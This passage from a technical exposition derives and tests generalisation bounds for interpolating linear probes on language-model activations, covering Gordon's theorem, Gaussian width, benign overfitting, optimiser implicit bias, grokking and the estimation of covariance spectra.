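Convexity plays no role in this direction of the inequality, which is fortunate, since maximising ‖v‖² is not a convex problem and K may have any shape. *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* (2026) relies on the same fact for non-convex sets in a different problem. A matching inequality in the other direction does need convexity, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed. Theorem 1 therefore comes with no general guarantee that some interpolator is as bad as the bound allows, although the junk-features model contains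 one. (There is also a technical obstacle, which is that Gordon's theorem requires bounded sets and λ can have any length. Koehler and colleagues first limit the length of λ and then let the limit grow.)

### From n equations to one inequality

The replacement problem is

max over v, min over λ of ‖v‖² + ‖λ‖⟨H, v⟩ + ⟨λ, ‖v‖G − ξ⟩.

For a given length of λ, the last term is smallest when λ points directly away from ‖v‖G − ξ. The two terms with λ then add up to

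‖λ‖ · (⟨H, v⟩ − ‖ ‖v‖G − ξ ‖).

If the bracket is negative, a long enough λ sends the expression to minus infinity. Only those v survive for which

‖ ‖v‖G − ξ ‖ ≤ ⟨H, v⟩.

The n equations Zv = ξ have become a single inequality. To simplify it, expand the square of the left-hand side:

‖v‖²‖G‖² − 2‖v‖⟨G, ξ⟩ + ‖ξ‖².

In high dimensions each part is predictable. The squared length of G is close to n, with a typical deviation of 4.5% when n = 1,000. The squared length of ξ is close to nσ². The two vectors are nearly perpendicular, since the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.03. The left-hand side squared is therefore close to n(‖v‖² + σ²), and ‖v‖² + σ² is the population loss. Every surviving candidate satisfies

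L(w) ≤ ⟨H, v⟩² / n, up to a factor close to 1.

This approximation involves only three random quantities, ‖G‖, ‖ξ‖ and ⟨G, ξ⟩, and none of them depends on v, so it holds for all candidates at once. The step adds no new assumption about the inputs, because G is Gaussian by construction, and it requires only that the noise have a predictable length.

It remains to find the largest possible ⟨H, v⟩. Since v = Σ^½w − Σ^½w*, it is at most

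sup |⟨H, Σ^½w⟩| + |⟨H, Σ^½w*⟩|,

where the supremum runs over K. Its expected value is the Gaussian width, and concentration keeps it within a small multiple of the radius above that value. The second term is the size of a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s*. Squaring the sum and dividing by n gives Theorem 1. The noise level has disappeared from the formula because it was part of L(w) on the left. It still has an indirect effect, since noisier labels need longer weights and so a larger K.

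With a split, the proof applies Gordon's theorem only to the part of the inputs that belongs to Σ₂. Let v₁ and v₂ be the two parts of v, and Z₁ the part of the random matrix that acts on v₁. The inequality becomes

‖ξ − Z₁v₁ − ‖v₂‖G‖ ≤ ⟨H, v₂⟩.

If the rank of Σ₁ is small compared with n, the squared length of Z₁v₁ is close to n‖v₁‖² for every v₁ at once, and all these vectors are nearly perpendicular to ξ and G. The square of the left-hand side is again close to n times the full population loss. The right-hand side contains only v₂, so the large-variance directions count towards the loss but not towards the width. This step relies less on the inputs being Gaussian than Gordon's theorem does, because sample covariances in a few dimensions are also accurate for many other distributions.

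### Norm balls

If K is the ball of weight vectors up to length B, and B ≥ ‖w*‖, Theorem 1 gives Corollary 2 of Koehler and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolator in the ball satisfies

L(w) ≤ (1 + γ) · B² · Tr Σ₂ / n,

where γ = C₁ · (√(log(1/δ)/r(Σ₂)) + √(log(1/δ)/n) + √(rank Σ₁/n)), provided that γ ≤ 1. To use it, someone has to choose a split. Corollary 1 removes the choice and proves the conjecture in its original form:

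L(w) ≤ (1 + γ) · B² · Tr Σ / n,

where γ is now at most a constant times (log(1/δ)/n)^¼.

The proof of Corollary 1 puts the k largest variances into Σ₁. Each is at least ‖Σ₂‖, so k‖Σ₂‖ ≤ Tr Σ. The radius term, relative to the main one, is then of order √(log(1/δ)/k), while the split adds √(k/n). A larger k shrinks the first and increases the second, and they balance when k is about √(n log(1/δ)), or 55 for 1,000 examples at 95% confidence. This generality comes with a slow rate, since halving γ takes sixteen times as many examples.

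Corollary 3 replaces Euclidean length by any other norm. Each norm ‖·‖ has a dual norm ‖u‖_*, which is the largest inner product between u and a vector of norm 1. The highest score in a ball of size B is B‖x‖_*, so the same argument gives

L(w) ≤ (1 + γ) · (B · E‖x₂‖_*)² / n,

where x₂ is the part of the input that belongs to Σ₂, and γ uses a version of the effective rank adapted to the norm.

For example, the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and its dual is the largest absolute coordinate of the input. If 4,096 activations are independent with variance 1, the Euclidean length of an input is about 64, but its largest absolute coordinate averages at most 4.25. The ℓ₁ bound is therefore lower whenever the ℓ₁ norm of w is less than about 15 times its Euclidean length. For a vector with s equal nonzero weights, this means s can be at most 227. However, fitting 1,000 noisy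 labels exactly takes at least 1,000 nonzero weights, so the ℓ₁ bound is lower for an interpolator only if a few of its weights are much larger than the rest. Koehler and colleagues used Corollary 3 to show that the interpolator with the smallest ℓ₁ norm can approach the lowest possible loss in a junk-features model, but their result requires the number of features to grow faster than exponentially in n, and a probe has far fewer features than that.

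### Models that almost fit

No computer reaches a training loss of exactly zero, and most probes stop well short of it. *Optimistic Rates* extends the theorem to every training loss. For a set K and a split as before, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w in K satisfies

√L(w) ≤ √(1 + β₂) · (√L̂(w) + W₂/√n + (R₂ + s*) · √(2 log(32/δ)/n)).

β₂ has the same form as β, but with a constant of 32 instead of up to 66, and β₂ must also be at most 1. Setting L̂(w) = 0 recovers Theorem 1 with the smaller constant. Ignoring the smaller terms, the square root of the population loss exceeds the square root of the training loss by at most W₂/√n. Older optimistic rates had the same form, but their constant was far too large for noisy interpolation.

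The proof works directly with the difference √L − √L̂, without requiring Zv = ξ. Since √L̂ equals ‖Zv − ξ‖/√n, and a length is the largest inner product with a unit vector, maximizing this difference is again a max-min problem containing ⟨λ, Zv⟩. Gordon's theorem lets us replace −‖Zv − ξ‖ by ⟨H, v⟩ − ‖ ‖v‖G − ξ ‖, where the last length is close to √(nL), as we have already seen. After dividing by √n, the two copies of √L nearly cancel and leave ⟨H, v⟩/√n, which the Gaussian width bounds.

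### Reading the norm off after training

Theorem 1 and its corollaries require the engineer to fix the set K in advance. For a norm ball, this means choosing the radius B before training. If the trained model's norm exceeds B, the guarantee doesn't cover it. The engineer can't set B to the measured norm afterwards, because K would then depend on the data.

Zhou and colleagues removed this problem with a stronger version of their result. It holds simultaneously for all dilations αK, meaning K scaled by any factor α ≥ 0, with W₂ and R₂ multiplied by α. For every draw of H, the highest score in αK is exactly α times the highest score in K. So if the highest score in K is not unusually far above its mean, the same is true for every dilation, and covering all sizes does not increase the failure probability.

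Let K be the ball of vectors up to length 1. A model w lies in the dilation with α = ‖w‖, and the leading terms of the bound become

L(w) ≤ (√L̂(w) + ‖w‖ · √(Tr Σ₂/n))².

The engineer can train first and then put the training loss and the norm of the trained weight vector into the bound. The condition B ≥ ‖w*‖ is no longer required. The engineer can even train a hundred probes with different penalties and keep the one with the lowest bound, because the guarantee holds for all of them simultaneously. The engineer still has to choose the norm and the split before seeing the data.

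As an example, suppose a penalised probe trained on 1,000 prompts has a training loss of 0.01 and a squared length of 0.04, and that Tr Σ₂ is 4,000. The root of the training loss is 0.1, and the norm term is √(0.04 × 4,000/1,000) = 0.4. The bound is 0.5² = 0.25. Simply adding the training loss to the bound for interpolators would give 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. If annotators mislabelled 5% of the prompts, that figure would be below the noise level of 0.19, and no predictor can have such a low loss. The missing 0.08 is the cross term 2 × 0.1 × 0.4. Small training losses therefore cost more than their size suggests, although at the level of rounding error the effect is negligible: a training loss of 10⁻¹² would add less than a millionth. (These are leading terms only. With a constant of 32, the condition β₂ ≤ 1 needs about 3,100 examples at 95% confidence.)

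### How closely the bound follows the true loss

Zhou and colleagues simulated regression with a squared-length penalty on 600 examples with about 12,000 features. One feature carried the signal and had variance 1, and the others had variance 0.0025. As they weakened the penalty, the training loss fell and the weights grew, but the bound stayed close to the population loss. Once the weights were longer than w*, the population loss barely changed.

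This flat stretch follows from the formula. At w* the training loss is about σ² and the norm term is small. At a good interpolator w′ the training loss is zero and the norm term is about σ. A fraction α of the way from w* to w′, the training errors have shrunk by the factor 1 − α, so the root of the training loss is (1 − α)σ, and the norm term is roughly ασ. These add up to about σ at every point, so the bound on the loss stays near σ². A penalised model of the same length fits the training data at least as well, so its bound is no worse. The argument holds only if there is an interpolator whose loss is close to the noise level. The strength of the penalty mattered for the hate-speech probes described earlier, which suggests that no such interpolator exists for their activations.

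The same theory can give exact answers when interpolation is impossible. *Optimistic Rates* contains a more general theorem in which any function F(w) that is very likely to exceed ⟨w − w*, x⟩ for all w at once can take the place of the width. If there are fewer weights than examples, √d · √(L(w) − σ²) works, up to small terms, and contains no norm at all. Take twice as many examples as weights and σ² = 0.19. Ordinary least squares then has a training loss of about 0.095, and the inequality reads

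√L ≤ √0.095 + √½ · √(L − 0.19).

The only value of L that satisfies it is 0.38, which matches the known population loss of least squares in this case.

The bound can be loose when F is a norm. Suppose all 4,096 activation directions have variance 1, the noise level is 0.19 and the true scores have variance 0.81. For 1,000 examples, the formulas of Zhou and colleagues give the minimum-norm interpolator a squared length of about 0.26 and a population loss of about 0.86. The leading term of the bound is 0.26 × 4,096/1,000, or about 1.06, which is higher than the loss of a probe that always outputs zero. Corollary 1 is even looser because it requires B to be at least ‖w*‖ = 0.9, which makes its leading term 3.3. An F that accounts for the angle between w and w* gives the correct 0.86, but it requires the length of w*, which the engineer doesn't know.

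## The norm of the fitted solution

The width bound takes the norm of the trained weights as given, so it is useful only if some weight vector with a small norm fits the training data, noise included. Koehler and colleagues therefore also bounded the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ. With both bounds, one can predict the loss before training a model and see how much it can fall with more data.

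### A short vector that fits the noise

Theorem 2 of Koehler and colleagues uses the same data model and covariance split as before. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ‖ ≤ ‖w*‖ + √(1 + ε) · σ√(n / Tr Σ₂).

The error term ε is at most a constant times (√(log(1/δ)/r(Σ₂)) + √(log(1/δ)/n) + n·log(1/δ)/R(Σ₂)), and the theorem requires ε ≤ 1. R(Σ₂) = (Tr Σ₂)² / Tr(Σ₂²) is a second effective rank, which equals k when k directions share the variance equally and is close to the number of dominant directions when a few have most of the variance.

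The proof constructs an interpolator. Since Y = Xw* + ξ, any vector u with Xu = ξ turns w* into a perfect fit, w* + u. The shortest interpolator is therefore no longer than ‖w*‖ + ‖u‖, and it remains to find a short u that fits only the noise. Length is a convex function, so the convex version of Gordon's theorem applies and gives the direction of the inequality that was missing for the worst-case loss. It replaces the n equations Xu = ξ by one condition,

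uᵀΣ₂u + σ² ≤ ⟨g, u⟩² / n,

where g is a random vector with covariance Σ₂. The most efficient way to make ⟨g, u⟩ large is to point u along g. The squared length of g is close to Tr Σ₂, and the variance along its direction is close to Tr(Σ₂²)/Tr Σ₂. Putting both into the condition and solving for the length of u gives

‖u‖² ≈ (σ²n / Tr Σ₂) · 1/(1 − n/R(Σ₂)).

The first factor is σ²n/λ from the junk-features model, with Tr Σ₂ in place of λ. The second accounts for having too few directions. Fitting the noise on one example disturbs the outputs on the others, and u has to be longer to correct for that. With 1,000 prompts, 4,096 activations of variance 1 and σ² = 0.19, the first factor is 0.046 and the second raises it to 0.061.

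### When overfitting is benign

The leading term of the width bound is ‖ŵ‖² · Tr Σ₂ / n. Substituting the limit on ‖ŵ‖ gives Theorem 3:

L(ŵ) ≤ (1 + γ)(1 + ε) · (σ + ‖w*‖√(Tr Σ₂/n))²,

where γ is the error term of the norm-ball bound. The right-hand side approaches σ², the best possible loss, if three quantities go to zero: rank(Σ₁)/n, ‖w*‖√(Tr Σ₂/n) and n/R(Σ₂). There have to be few large-variance directions compared with n, so that the data determine their weights. The remaining directions need little variance in total, but they have to spread it over many more than n directions. These last two demands pull against each other.

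Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, had already found nearly the same conditions by analysing ŵ directly, and gave the phenomenon its name. They sort the variances from largest to smallest and let k* be the smallest number of directions one must remove before the effective rank r of the rest reaches a constant times n. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

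σ² · (k*/n + n/R),

where R is the second effective rank of what remains. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* weights from n noisy examples, and the second is the cost of hiding the noise in the other directions. Because Bartlett and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form, the conditions on k* and R are necessary as well as sufficient. Koehler and colleagues improve on the sufficient conditions in one respect. They need only Tr Σ₂ to be small compared with n, where the earlier result needs the whole trace, so a few very large variances do no harm. Neither paper gives all the constants, however, so the theorems describe when interpolation works without giving the engineer a number.

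Overfitting is benign for few covariances. If the inputs have infinitely many directions and the k-th variance is 1/(k^α · ln^β(k+1)), it is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. If the variances fall faster, there are too few small ones to absorb the noise, and if they fall more slowly, their sum is infinite. The conditions are less restrictive in finite dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues also consider variances that fall exponentially, with the same small variance added to every direction. Overfitting is then benign if the number of directions grows faster than n and the total added variance grows more slowly than n, without being exponentially small.

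A probe can't meet the condition on R in the limit, because it has 4,096 activations however many prompts the engineer collects, so R is at most 4,096. With 1,000 prompts, n/R is therefore at least 0.24. If all directions have equal variance, fitting the noise adds about σ²n/(d − n), or 0.061, to the loss, which is a third of the noise level. With 4,000 prompts it adds about 8. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) show in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that the loss diverges as the number of examples approaches the number of features, so more data can make an interpolating probe much worse. The problem is visible in the measured norm. If the true scores have variance 0.81, the leading term of the bound at 4,000 prompts is about 9.0 and the loss is about 8.2.

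### The noise floor

As in the junk-features model, the growth of the norm cancels the factor 1/n in the bound, so the noise contributes σ² at every sample size. Only the second term in Theorem 3, ‖w*‖√(Tr Σ₂/n), shrinks as n grows.

Take σ² = 0.5, ‖w*‖² = 0.5 and Tr Σ₂ = 10, and ignore γ and ε:

| Examples | Limit on ‖ŵ‖ | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.9 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 10.7 | 0.57 |
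| 20,000 | 32.3 | 0.52 |

The bound never goes below 0.5, the loss of the best possible predictor, and this limits what a certificate can claim. With 5% of the labels wrong, the floor is 0.19 for any number of prompts. Reducing the mislabelling to 1% lowers it to 0.04, so careful relabelling can achieve something that more data cannot. (A squared loss of 0.19 is not an error rate of 19%; converting one into the other takes a further argument.)

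The engineer would rather certify the excess loss, L − σ², which excludes the loss due to the annotators' mistakes. That requires knowing σ². If the bound is 0.21 and the noise level lies somewhere between 0.15 and 0.19, the limit on the excess is anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06. This problem has no general solution. Koehler and colleagues recount Bartlett and Long's proof that no tight bound on the excess loss can depend only on the learned predictor and the sample size. That result does not apply to the width bound, which limits L itself and uses the fact that the training loss is zero.

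### Predicted and measured norms

Koehler and colleagues simulated the same signal and noise with 200 examples. One feature has variance 1 and carries the signal, the others are junk, and the number of features varies. They compared the loss of ŵ, averaged over 400 trials, with ‖ŵ‖² · Tr Σ / n, using the norm actually reached and the full trace. If the junk has total variance 10, spread over 10,000 features, a direct calculation gives ŵ a squared norm of about 10.6 and a loss of about 0.51. Their formula gives 0.58, and the zero predictor has a loss of 1.

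This is much better than the 0.75 in the table, even though the formula counts the signal feature's variance too. The difference comes from the first step of the construction, which adds the lengths of w* and u. Here the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add instead: 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, not (0.71 + 3.16)² = 15.0. For the probe with 4,096 equal variances the loss of precision is worse. The prediction for the squared norm is 1.3 and the true value 0.26, and Theorem 3 gives a bound above 5 for a probe with a loss of 0.86. An engineer should therefore use the measured norm and keep Theorem 2 for planning. (Even then, 0.58 is only a leading term.)

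A short vector is evidence of good predictions only if the trace is also small. Hastie and colleagues point out that ŵ generally gets shorter as features are added, because it can fit the data with smaller weights on more of them. But if all features have variance 1, its loss approaches that of the zero predictor as features are added. With 200 examples, 2,000 such features and the signal and noise as above, ŵ has a squared length of only 0.11, but its loss is 1.01 and the bound is 1.06.

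*Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* explicitly assumes the condition that matters here, that fitting noise takes a longer vector than fitting the signal. In the example with 10,000 junk features, labels that follow the signal exactly add less than 0.5 to the squared length, whereas noise of the same variance adds about 10. With the probe's 4,096 equal variances, a unit of signal variance adds 0.24 and a unit of noise variance adds 0.32, so the norm is of little use for telling them apart.

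### Which interpolator the optimiser reaches

A small linear probe can be fitted with the closed formula for ŵ, so the optimiser doesn't matter. Larger models need iterative training, and the norm then depends on the method. For squared loss, the gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent that starts from zero can only reach weight vectors of that form. The only one that fits the data is ŵ. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains that the argument also covers random mini-batches and the usual forms of momentum, and that the step size doesn't matter as long as training converges.

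No finite weights minimise the logistic loss on separable data. As training continues, the direction of the weights converges to that of the largest-margin boundary, but their norm keeps growing, so it depends on when training stopped.

Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. Researchers often study it through a simpler method, SignSGD, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. When each step uses all the data, the method is called SignGD. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) show in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* that, for regression on a single input, SignGD started from zero with shrinking steps reaches the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. If the input is (1, 2) and the label is 1, gradient descent ends at (0.2, 0.4) and SignGD at (⅓, ⅓), which is slightly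 longer, but its largest weight is smaller. The result does not extend to every dataset. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with squared loss in which steepest descent for another norm misses the minimum-norm solution, even with infinitely small steps.

The difference can be large. In the example with 10,000 junk features, the interpolator with the smallest maximum weight has no weight above about 0.055, even on the signal feature, where the correct value is 0.71. It memorises the labels almost entirely through the junk features, and its loss is about 0.96. Its squared Euclidean length is about 30, so the Euclidean bound is 1.5 even with the smaller trace Tr Σ₂.

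Theorems 4 and 5 of Koehler and colleagues cover such cases. For any norm, they replace √(Tr Σ₂) by the expected dual norm of x₂, the part of the input that belongs to Σ₂, so that

L(ŵ) ≤ (1 + γ)(1 + ε) · (σ + ‖w*‖ · E‖x₂‖_* / √n)².

Changing the norm changes the second term but not the noise floor. For the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values, which averages 252 for the junk features. With the measured maximum of 0.055, the leading term of the bound is (0.055 × 252)²/200, or 0.96, which matches the loss. The bound in the right norm is accurate here, and it shows that the model is bad. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* gives the corresponding conditions for N junk features of variance s² each. s²N must be far below n for the Euclidean norm, and s²N² must be far below n for the maximum norm.

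In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) prove an extreme version for noiseless data with a sparse signal. They construct a family of norms that blend the sum of absolute weights with the maximum weight. As one parameter crosses a threshold, the held-out error of the minimum-norm solution jumps from zero to that of a model that always predicts zero, while the training error stays at zero.

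The norm Adam favours depends on training details that engineers rarely choose for this purpose. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, study classification with losses of the logistic type and idealise Adam as a continuous process on the full dataset. For linear models with a decaying learning rate, Adam's direction maximises the margin relative to the largest weight. They prove the same result for a constant learning rate under a further assumption about the gradients. But for deep linear networks with three or more layers and a constant rate, they show that no squared norm describes the solutions Adam favours. Each run maximises a margin in a weighted Euclidean norm, and the norm's weights depend on the path training took. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that Adam no longer favours a small maximum weight when it updates on small batches. It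 also proves that Signum, a sign-based method with momentum, still does if the momentum is close to 1. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) finds that SignSGD with one example per update and no momentum converges to an average of signs that depends on the data, at least for a simple family of orthogonal inputs.

The bound holds for any linear interpolator, however it was produced, so an engineer can apply it without settling these questions. An engineer who is unsure which norm to use can choose two in advance, compute the bound for each at half the permitted failure probability, and report the smaller of the two bounds.

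### Weight decay after a perfect fit

Gradient descent never changes the component of the starting weights that is perpendicular to the training inputs. If the probe's 4,096 weights start as random numbers with standard deviation 0.02, this component, which has 3,096 dimensions, has a squared length of about 1.24. Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026) show in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* that when the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, this squared length adds directly to the expected loss. The probe therefore does worse than one that always outputs zero, even though its starting weights look negligible.

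Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, gradually removes the leftover perpendicular part. Training on the data counteracts this shrinking in the components that affect the training outputs, but nothing counteracts it in the perpendicular directions. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies the perpendicular part by 1 − ηλ. If both are 0.01, reducing its squared length a hundredfold takes about 23,000 steps. The training loss may have become negligible long before then.

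This may explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to predict well only much later. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves that, for very small learning rates and weight decay, gradient descent after a perfect fit in effect minimises the norm among the solutions with zero loss. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) describes the same slow phase, which lasts for a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives the delay in steps for plain gradient descent as proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norms before and after the delay, divided by ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Across 293 training runs on small algorithmic tasks, the predicted inverse relationship between delay and weight decay fitted the results with an R² of 0.97.

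Muscarnera and colleagues use the idea to speed up training. They first fit the data without weight decay, then add weight decay and momentum of 1 − 2√(ηλ). In theory this reduces the time scale from 1/(ηλ) steps to 1/√(ηλ), or from 10,000 to 100 in the example above. They also trained networks with starting weights of different sizes to fit the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 perfectly. The test loss grew roughly with the cube of the final norm, rather than its square as in the linear theory.

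The norm may not fully explain delayed generalisation. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which the delay can persist without weight decay. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes a control experiment with matched norms, in which generalisation improved shortly after a change in the network's internal representations rather than in its norm. This matters little for a linear probe, because the width bound is a theorem about the norm and holds whether or not the norm causes the improvement. But it is a reason not to treat a falling norm in a deep network as evidence of safety.

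### Measuring from pretrained weights

Fine-tuning starts from weights w₀ that some earlier training produced. For a linear model with squared loss, gradient descent then reaches the interpolator closest to w₀, which may be far from zero. The relevant length is ‖w − w₀‖, and the theorem adapts easily. Subtracting Xw₀ from both sides of Xw = Y gives a new regression problem with the same inputs and noise, in which the unknown vector is w* − w₀. The combined bound becomes, to leading order,

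(σ + ‖w* − w₀‖√(Tr Σ₂/n))².

If earlier training has already brought the weights nine tenths of the way to w*, the bound in the table for 200 examples falls from 0.75 to 0.52, the same drop that a hundred times more data would give. The floor stays at 0.5 because the new labels are as noisy as before.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) makes the same substitution in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues. It also shows that distance alone is a poor guide, because it matters whether the old and new weights differ in directions of large or small variance. In tests on pairs of digit-recognition tasks with 15 training examples, the squared distance explained 68% of the variation in accuracy and the adapted bound explained 75%. The paper's own bound, which treats the two kinds of direction separately, explained 89%.

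The centre w₀ has to be independent of the training sample. Otherwise the engineer could centre the ball on the trained weights, measure a distance of zero and certify a loss of zero. Less obvious versions of this error are easy to make. A team might update last year's probe with a dataset that includes last year's prompts, which makes the centre depend on part of the sample. The team can avoid this by computing the bound only from prompts that weren't used to train the old probe. A team might also try several starting points and keep the one closest to the final weights. This is legitimate if all the starting points were fixed in advance and the team divides the failure probability among them.

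*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) imposes the same condition in a bound for networks fine-tuned from a hand-constructed starting point. The bound limits the gap between training and population loss to at most a constant times the permitted distance from the start, divided by the square root of the number of examples. It is harder to show that a language model's pretrained weights meet the condition, because the pretraining text may contain the public prompts that the engineer now uses for training. Fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee that the weights stay close to the start. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they can move substantially, and controls the distance with an explicit penalty, which can reduce performance if it is too strong.

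## What the data can reveal about their own geometry

The width bound combines facts about the trained probe, which the engineer can read off, with facts about the source of the prompts, which the engineer knows only through a sample. For Gaussian inputs and labels of ±1, the quantities divide as follows:

| Quantity | What the engineer can find out |
|---|---|
| Number of examples n, failure probability δ | Known |
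| Training loss L̂(w), length ‖w‖ | Known exactly |
| Tr Σ | Estimate within a few percent |
| Largest variance ‖Σ‖ | Sample value, usually too high |
| Effective rank R(Σ) of all directions | Estimate, after correcting a large bias |
| Best split, with Tr Σ₂, r(Σ₂) and R(Σ₂) | Not observed |
| True weights w* | Length unknown, but the standard deviation of their score is at most 1 |
| Noise level σ² | Not observed |

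The training labels give little information about the last two rows. The probe can fit any labels, so its training errors are zero whether σ² is large or small. We can add to w* any vector perpendicular to all 1,000 training inputs without changing the training labels, so the labels put no upper limit on ‖w*‖. A second annotator can provide some information about σ², because two people who each mislabel 5% of prompts independently will disagree on 9.5% of them. Their disagreements will not reveal the prompts that both mislabel.

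### The trace is easy to estimate

The squared length of a Gaussian input is λ₁z₁² + … + λ_d z_d², where the λs are the variances along the principal directions and the zs are independent standard normal numbers. Each z² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared length has mean Tr Σ and variance 2 Tr(Σ²). Averaging over n inputs divides the variance by n. Relative to the trace, the typical error of the average is therefore

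√(2 Tr(Σ²)/n) / Tr Σ = √(2 / (n · R(Σ))).

With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 equal variances, the error is 0.07%. If one direction has half the variance, R(Σ) is about 4 and the error rises to 2.2%. R(Σ) is always at least 1, so the error with 1,000 prompts is at most 4.5%. The estimate doesn't use labels, so the engineer can improve it cheaply by adding unlabelled prompts.

### The individual variances are not

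A thousand activation vectors vary in at most 1,000 directions. If all 4,096 true variances equal 1, the sample covariance matrix has at least 3,096 eigenvalues of exactly zero. The rest account for the whole trace, so they average about 4.1, and the Marčenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory puts them between about 1.05 and 9.1. The sample therefore suggests a few strong directions and many empty ones, although the source varies equally in every direction. The largest sample eigenvalue overstates ‖Σ‖, which makes a bound more cautious.

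The distortion is largest in the settings where interpolation works best. Bartlett and Long point out that under benign overfitting, all but a small fraction of the sample eigenvalues are within a constant factor of each other, whatever the true variances are. In the earlier example with 200 inputs and 10,000 junk features of variance 0.001, the nonzero junk eigenvalues lie between about 0.037 and 0.065, roughly 37 to 65 times the true value.

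Statisticians can correct part of this. El Karoui (2018), in *Spectrum estimation for large dimensional covariance matrices using random matrix theory*, works backwards from the Marčenko–Pastur law to estimate the true variances. But *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) explains that when d and n grow in proportion, no method can consistently recover the full covariance matrix, which also includes the directions that a covariance split needs. *Spectrum Estimation from Samples* (2016), which considers far fewer examples than dimensions, also treats recovering the variances and recovering the matrix as different problems.

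The effective rank R(Σ) is easier. Neuroscientists call it the participation ratio, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, studied what happens when one computes it from sample eigenvalues. For an engineer who records every activation, their approximation reduces to

1/(naive estimate) ≈ 1/n + 1/R(Σ).

With n = 1,000 prompts and a true R of 4,096, the naive estimate of R is about 804. This estimate can never exceed n, so it makes n/R at least 1 for every dataset. Benign overfitting requires n/R to be small, so the naive estimate would never detect it.

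The error comes from pairing inputs with themselves. Tr(Σ²) is the expected value of ⟨x, x′⟩² for two independent inputs, but the naive formula averages ⟨x, x′⟩² over all pairs, including those with x = x′, for which the value is far larger. Chun and colleagues leave those pairs out. For 1,000 Gaussian inputs with equal variances, the corrected estimate has an error well under 1%. They found their estimate stable as the sample size changed, both for brain recordings and for the activations of a language model.

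Unfortunately, the bound on the norm of ŵ depends on R(Σ₂), the effective rank of the tail. If one direction has half of the variance and 4,095 others share the rest equally, R(Σ) is about 4 but R(Σ₂) is 4,095.

### A bound made only of observable quantities

Corollary 1 of Koehler and colleagues comes closest to a computable certificate because nobody has to find a split. However, it requires B to be at least ‖w*‖, and its error term γ contains an unspecified constant.

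The more general theorem of Zhou and colleagues in *Optimistic Rates*, which replaces the width by a function F(w), avoids both problems. For F(w), one can take ‖w‖ times an upper limit on the length of a fresh input, plus 2.5 to allow for the true score, whose standard deviation is at most 1. With more than a thousand training inputs, the longest of them almost certainly provides a high enough limit. Putting this into their theorem gives, with about 95% confidence and for every w,

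L(w) ≤ (1 + 14√(6.9/n)) · (√L̂(w) + (‖w‖ · max‖xᵢ‖ + 2.5)/√n)²,

provided that n is at least about 1,350. The engineer can observe everything on the right-hand side.

The explicit constants can make the certified loss more than twice the bound's main term, ‖w‖² · Tr Σ / n. Suppose an interpolating probe has 2,000 training examples, all inputs have nearly the same length, and the main term equals the noise level of 0.19. The certified loss is then 0.44, which is still well below 1.

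The unsplit bound is much looser when a few directions have most of the variance. If those directions have a share p of the variance, the full trace is 1/(1 − p) times the trace of the remaining directions. With a noise level of 0.19, even if the split bound is exactly right, the unsplit bound is above 1 once p exceeds 81%. Chun and colleagues cite a finding that the largest R(Σ) directions typically explain 70% to 80% of the variance, and leaving those in would multiply the bound by 3.3 to 5. The explicit version is looser still because it uses the longest input. In the example where one direction has half of the variance, the longest of 2,000 inputs has a squared length of over 50,000, compared with a full trace of 8,190 and a tail trace of 4,095.

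The main obstacle to splitting is again the size of the constants, not finding the strong directions. Koehler and colleagues remark that their generalisation bounds hold for any two covariance matrices that add up to Σ, so the engineer can use approximate principal directions chosen from a separate set of unlabelled prompts. With 1,000 such prompts, the top sample direction in this example would capture about 99.9% of the dominant direction's variance. But even with the constant of 32 in *Optimistic Rates*, splitting off a single direction takes about 7,600 examples at 95% confidence, and a probe with 4,096 weights can't in general fit that many exactly.

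*A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2022) removes w* from the bound and allows the label to be any function of a few linear scores and independent noise, so labels can be ±1. But its theorem bounds only a fraction of L(w), and that fraction depends on how heavy the tails of the loss are. For Gaussian inputs and a label that depends on one score, the fraction is positive only once there are nearly 12,000 examples.

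### Two sources that produce the same model

A certifier would prefer a formula that needs only the trained model and holds for any reasonable data source, Gaussian or not. Bartlett and Long showed that no such formula can be tight for the excess loss of the minimum-norm interpolator.

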